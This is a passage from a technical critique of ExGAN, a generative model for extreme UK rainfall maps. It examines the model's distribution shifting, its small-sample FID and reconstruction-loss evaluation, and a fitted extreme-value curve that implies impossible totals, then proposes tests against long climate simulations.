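Only about 128 training days are that wet, which is very few for a GAN, so ExGAN adds generated maps through a procedure called distribution shifting. It first trains a GAN on all the days. It then replaces the driest quarter of the real maps with the wettest maps from a large generated batch, retrains the GAN on the new set, and repeats the process, keeping three quarters of the remaining real maps each time. After ten rounds, 5.6% (0.75¹⁰) of the real maps remain, or about 144 maps among some 2,400 generated ones. In the last rounds, the GAN therefore learns mostly from maps generated in earlier rounds, including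 their errors.

The final GAN trains on this set with each map's total rainfall as an extra input. A user who wants a map with extremeness probability τ looks up the matching total on a generalised Pareto curve fitted to the totals, then gives the generator that total and 20 random numbers. The curve, not the generator, determines how often a total occurs.

The baseline is a DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN, which is trained on all the days and not given a rainfall total. The middle row below is for ExGAN without distribution shifting.

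| Model | FID | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 0.0406 ± 0.0063 | 0.0292 |
| ExGAN without shifting | 0.0493 ± 0.0097 | 0.0166 |
| ExGAN | 0.0236 ± 0.0037 | 0.0172 |

ExGAN is also fast. It generated 100 maps in 0.002 seconds at every τ tested, while DCGAN took 7.6 seconds at τ = 0.01 because it had to generate and discard many ordinary maps.

The total rainfall in ExGAN's maps differed from the requested total by 3.14% on average, so the user can control the total. This control is easy to achieve, though, because multiplying a real map by a constant can match the requested total exactly. The UK Government did something similar when it increased the rainfall of January 2014 by 30%.

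The percentage also depends on where zero is on the scale. *ExGANRecLoss.py*, the released script that computes the loss, uses cells scaled from −1, for no rain, to 1, for the heaviest rain the generator can produce. A map at the script's threshold for extremes averages −0.946. An error of 3.14% on that number is 0.030, more than half of the 0.054 difference between the map and a completely dry one. The result is therefore reassuring only if the percentage was calculated on rainfall rather than on these scaled values.

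### FID on 57 maps

The test period has 1,339 days, so about 67 would pass the 95th percentile if rainfall had not changed. The script loads 57 such days. FID here uses 128 features, so with only 57 real images, their covariance matrix has zero variance in at least 72 directions. As with any FID on so few images, part of the score is sampling error that differs between generators.

The features come from an autoencoder that Bhatia and colleagues trained on the test data. *Streaming Anomaly Detection* (Bhatia, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the ExGAN study, describes a network with one layer that reduces the 4,096 cells to 128 features and another that expands them again. The network has about 1.05 million weights, while the 57 test maps contain only about 233,000 cell values. Because it also has more features than there are test maps, it could in principle store every one. Its training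 also did not require it to represent rain in places that were dry on all 57 days, so a generated storm there might hardly affect the score.

The autoencoder minimised absolute error, which is another reason to doubt that its features respond well to heavy rain. The constant prediction with the smallest absolute error is the median, which is zero for a cell that is dry on more than half the test days, however heavy the rain is on the others.

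The comparison between ExGAN and DCGAN was fairer than most. Bhatia explains that the team drew 1/τ times as many maps from DCGAN and kept only the most extreme, which at τ = 0.05 would mean drawing 20 maps for every one kept. DCGAN generates mainly ordinary days, so comparing its unfiltered output with real extremes would have favored ExGAN for a trivial reason. The team also repeated the comparison five times and reported a p-value of 0.002 for the difference in FID. Chance variation between runs is therefore an unlikely explanation, but all five runs used the same few real maps, so the p-value doesn't account for which storms happened to fall in the test period.

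FID gives some evidence that ExGAN's extremes resemble real ones more than DCGAN's do, on average. But "extreme" here means the wettest 5% of days, about 18 days a year. The team drew ExGAN's values of τ uniformly from zero up to a limit. If that limit was 0.05, to match the test set, only 2% of the generated maps had τ below 0.001, and 0.2% had τ below 0.0001. So ExGAN could have produced nonsense at τ = 0.0001 and kept almost the same FID.

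### A search that starts with the right total

Both models' scores are ordinary latent-search losses, averaged over the cells of each map. ExGAN's generator receives the test map's true total rainfall as an extra input, whereas the search with DCGAN must match both the total and the pattern by adjusting only 20 latent numbers.

Both searches start with every latent number at zero. At that point ExGAN already generates a map with about the right amount of rain, while DCGAN probably generates something close to an ordinary day, which is much drier. Since a search can get stuck before it reaches a good match, ExGAN benefits from a better starting point as well as an extra piece of information.

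Total rainfall alone can't explain the whole gap of 0.012. The squared error per cell is the squared difference between the two maps' averages plus the variance, across cells, of the difference between the maps. If DCGAN's search had returned a dry map for a test map at the threshold, the difference in averages would have added only 0.054², or about 0.003. Most of the gap must therefore come from ExGAN matching the pattern of rain more closely, perhaps because a map with the right total tends to have rain over about the right area.

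Without distribution shifting, the step that was supposed to teach the generator about extremes, ExGAN had a reconstruction loss of 0.0166 (the middle row of the results table), slightly better than the full method's 0.0172. This version trained on the same ordinary days as DCGAN, but also took each map's total rainfall as an input. The improvement over DCGAN's 0.0292 therefore came with the total, and shifting did not add to it.

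FID gives the opposite result. Supplying the total without shifting gave an FID of 0.0493, no better than DCGAN's, and adding shifting halved it. A researcher would therefore drop distribution shifting if they relied on reconstruction loss but consider it essential if they relied on FID.

Bhatia also reports what happened when the team made the shifting more gradual, with more rounds and smaller steps but about the same total shift:

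| Share of real maps kept each round | Rounds | FID | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 2 | 0.0367 ± 0.0096 | 0.0173 |
| 0.49 | 4 | 0.0304 ± 0.0109 | 0.0173 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 0.0236 ± 0.0037 | 0.0172 |
| 0.90 | 27 | 0.0223 ± 0.0121 | 0.0169 |

From the first row to the last, FID fell by 39% and the loss by 2%. With five runs each, the fall in FID is only about twice its standard error, so the trend is less certain than the 39% suggests. But the two scores responded so differently to the same change that they are not both measuring how well the model generalises.

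The paper and the code also use different step sizes, which changes how far the search can go. The paper describes 2,000 steps of 0.001 with the Adam update rule, which moves each latent number by at most roughly the step size at each step. No number could then get much further than 2 from zero. About 61% of random latent vectors have at least one of their 20 numbers beyond that, so the search would miss many maps that the generator can produce. In *ExGANRecLoss.py* the step is 0.01, which raises the limit to about 20. The search can then reach any latent vector likely to be drawn at random, but also many that would practically never be drawn.

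Simple reference values would make the loss easier to interpret. ExGAN's loss of 0.0172 corresponds to a typical error of 0.13 per cell, more than twice the average rainfall per cell in a map at the threshold. This may be unavoidable, since rain is concentrated in a few cells and small shifts in its position add heavily to the loss. But without reference values, it is unclear whether a completely dry map, or the most similar map from the training years, would have scored about as well.

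### Extremes the record doesn't contain

The test maps were new to the model, but most were probably no wetter than maps it had trained on. If rainfall didn't change between the two periods, the test period would contain, on average, about 0.5 days wetter than the wettest day of the training period. The other 56 or so test maps would have totals within the training range, so reproducing them tests interpolation between known extremes.

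Bhatia and colleagues also show maps for τ = 0.0001. A day that extreme comes on average once in 10,000 days, or about 27 years, but the training record covers only seven years. The chance that the test period contains at least one such day is about one in eight. The real data are therefore too limited to check ExGAN's maps for that level, and the maps' accuracy depends on the fitted curve.

The released script includes what appear to be the curve's parameters: a threshold of −0.946, a scale of 0.0076 and a shape of 1.33. This shape is extraordinarily heavy. Any value of 1 or more means an infinite average. *Modelling and simulating spatial extremes by combining extreme value theory*, the GAN study that tested extremal correlations, found shapes between −0.15 and 0.25 for winter rainfall maxima at single places in western Europe. If 5% of days exceed the threshold, the script's parameters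 give these totals:

| τ | Average wait | Total, as a multiple of the threshold total | Share of the largest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 days | 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.01 | 100 days | 1.8 | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | 2.7 years | 20 | 54% |
| 0.0001 | 27 years | 411 | 1,110% |

A map's total rainfall is highest when every cell holds the maximum. ExGAN can't exceed that total because its last layer keeps every cell between −1 and 1. If these parameters set ExGAN's target totals, its maps at τ = 0.0001 can't reach their target, which is 11 times the most rain a map can hold. A map could hold the target total at τ = 0.001, but that total is 20 times the rain of an already very wet day.

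One of the study's results fits this explanation. At τ = 0.001, DCGAN failed to produce a single map within 10% of the requested total in an hour, though it had needed only 7.6 seconds for 100 maps at τ = 0.01. If its totals had roughly the right frequencies, 100 maps at τ = 0.001 should have taken about ten times as long, or a minute or two. Either DCGAN's tail was far too thin or the requested total was far too high. The study counts the failure against DCGAN, but the curve suggests the second explanation.

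FID and reconstruction loss can't detect a problem like this. The loss uses each test map's true total, so it doesn't depend on the curve. A badly wrong curve could change FID, but only through the average and spread of the generated extremes, most of which are close to the threshold.

Local peaks are another gap. The original maps measure 813 by 1,051 cells, so each cell of the reduced maps covers about 209 original cells. This reduction would remove most cloudbursts before training. The generator's output is also capped, so no cell can be wetter than the value mapped to 1 during data preparation. If that value came from the training record, ExGAN can't generate a new local rainfall record and can only spread heavy rain over more cells.

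Choosing national total rainfall as the measure of extremeness also limits what the maps can be used for. Moderate rain over half the country can add up to more than a catastrophic storm over one city. An engineer in Houston needs maps of catastrophic storms over that city, which may not rank as extreme by national total. An insurer needs to know which places flood together, and neither score tests that separately.

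### How later studies treated the evaluation

Bhatia's thesis repeats the scores and the conclusion without adding tests of the tail. Bhatia acknowledges, however, that the method has no theoretical guarantees and could do harm if the samples are unrealistic or leave out possible extremes. Bhatia calls for more work on whether the method is reliable enough for stress-testing.

The survey by Gu and colleagues is more favourable. It recommends ExGAN's autoencoder features as a more accurate and sensitive basis for FID in the tail, and the reconstruction loss as a useful complement for checking individual rare events. The first recommendation is partly right, since features from rainfall data make more sense than features from photographs. But the survey doesn't mention how few maps the encoder and the covariance depend on.

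The ExGAN experiment didn't test whether minimising reconstruction error helps a generator to learn the fine structure of extremes, although the survey also describes it as evidence for this. *ExGANRecLoss.py* computes the loss with a generator that is already trained, and the search changes only the latent vectors. The survey's table of evaluation methods lists only ExGAN under reconstruction loss, so pairing FID with reconstruction loss has not become a standard test for extremes.

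*Modelling and simulating spatial extremes by combining extreme value theory* is more critical of ExGAN. It objects that ExGAN doesn't use extreme value theory for the rainfall at each location; ExGAN applies the theory only to the total. It also objects that ExGAN's normally distributed latent numbers may be unsuitable for heavy-tailed data. The paper's alternative, evtGAN, fits a separate extreme value curve to the yearly maxima at each location and uses a GAN only to model how the locations vary together. Trained on 50 years of simulated weather, evtGAN generated values well beyond the training range, while a DCGAN stayed within it.

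That contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. The DCGAN's output was converted back to rainfall using the training values, so it couldn't have exceeded them, while evtGAN's output can exceed them because its fitted curves extend beyond them. The match in extremal correlations described earlier is more informative, because the GAN had to learn those correlations from the 50 years of training data.

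Other studies have extended the approach to several quantities at once. According to *Simulation of Multivariate Extremes*, the GPGAN model explicitly uses the theory of joint extremes, which many earlier GANs did not. *Combining deep generative models with extreme value theory for synthetic hazard simulation* (2023) describes the wind GAN mentioned earlier, a DCGAN trained on 1,000 samples. This GAN made the worst events coincide too rarely and generated too few samples near the highest percentiles at each location. Direct checks revealed these faults, which are the ones an insurer would most want to know about.

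### A test that could settle the question

Some checks need no new data. If the fitted curve is right, the 1,339 days of the test period should include about 13 with rainfall above the total for τ = 0.01, and one or two above the total for τ = 0.001. Counting them would be a weak test, but it would probably be enough to reject a curve that predicts 20 times the threshold rainfall every 2.7 years. Restricting DCGAN's search to latent vectors that produce the correct total would show how much of the gap in reconstruction loss remains.

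A model's output for days that come once in decades can be tested against a simulated climate long enough to contain many of them. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) did this for heat in the Middle East and North Africa in *Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling*. They took a 1,000-year climate simulation, set 660 years aside, and trained their GAN on 36 consecutive years from the rest. They then compared its output with the withheld years on the return levels of the yearly maximum temperature averaged over the region, the area and intensity of hot spells, and the extremal correlations between pairs of locations. They repeated the experiment with six different 36-year periods, which shows how much the result depends on the years used for training.

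The same design could be used to test ExGAN. A developer could train it on seven simulated years and generate maps for τ = 0.0001. A withheld period of 660 years would contain about 24 days at least that extreme, and the 10,560-year ensemble that Paciorek and Cooley used for the United States would contain about 385. The developer could then compare the generated maps with the withheld days on total rainfall, rainfall in the wettest cell, and how often pairs of regions have extreme rain together. Repeating this with other seven-year periods would show how often the fitted curve is badly wrong.

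The comparison should also include real training maps scaled up to the requested total. These have realistic patterns and exactly the right total, and they take almost no computation to make. If ExGAN can't match the withheld extremes better than the scaled maps do, it adds little. A good result would still apply only to the simulated climate. It would not reduce the uncertainty about how often a 27-year storm occurs in the real climate, which comes from having only seven years of data.
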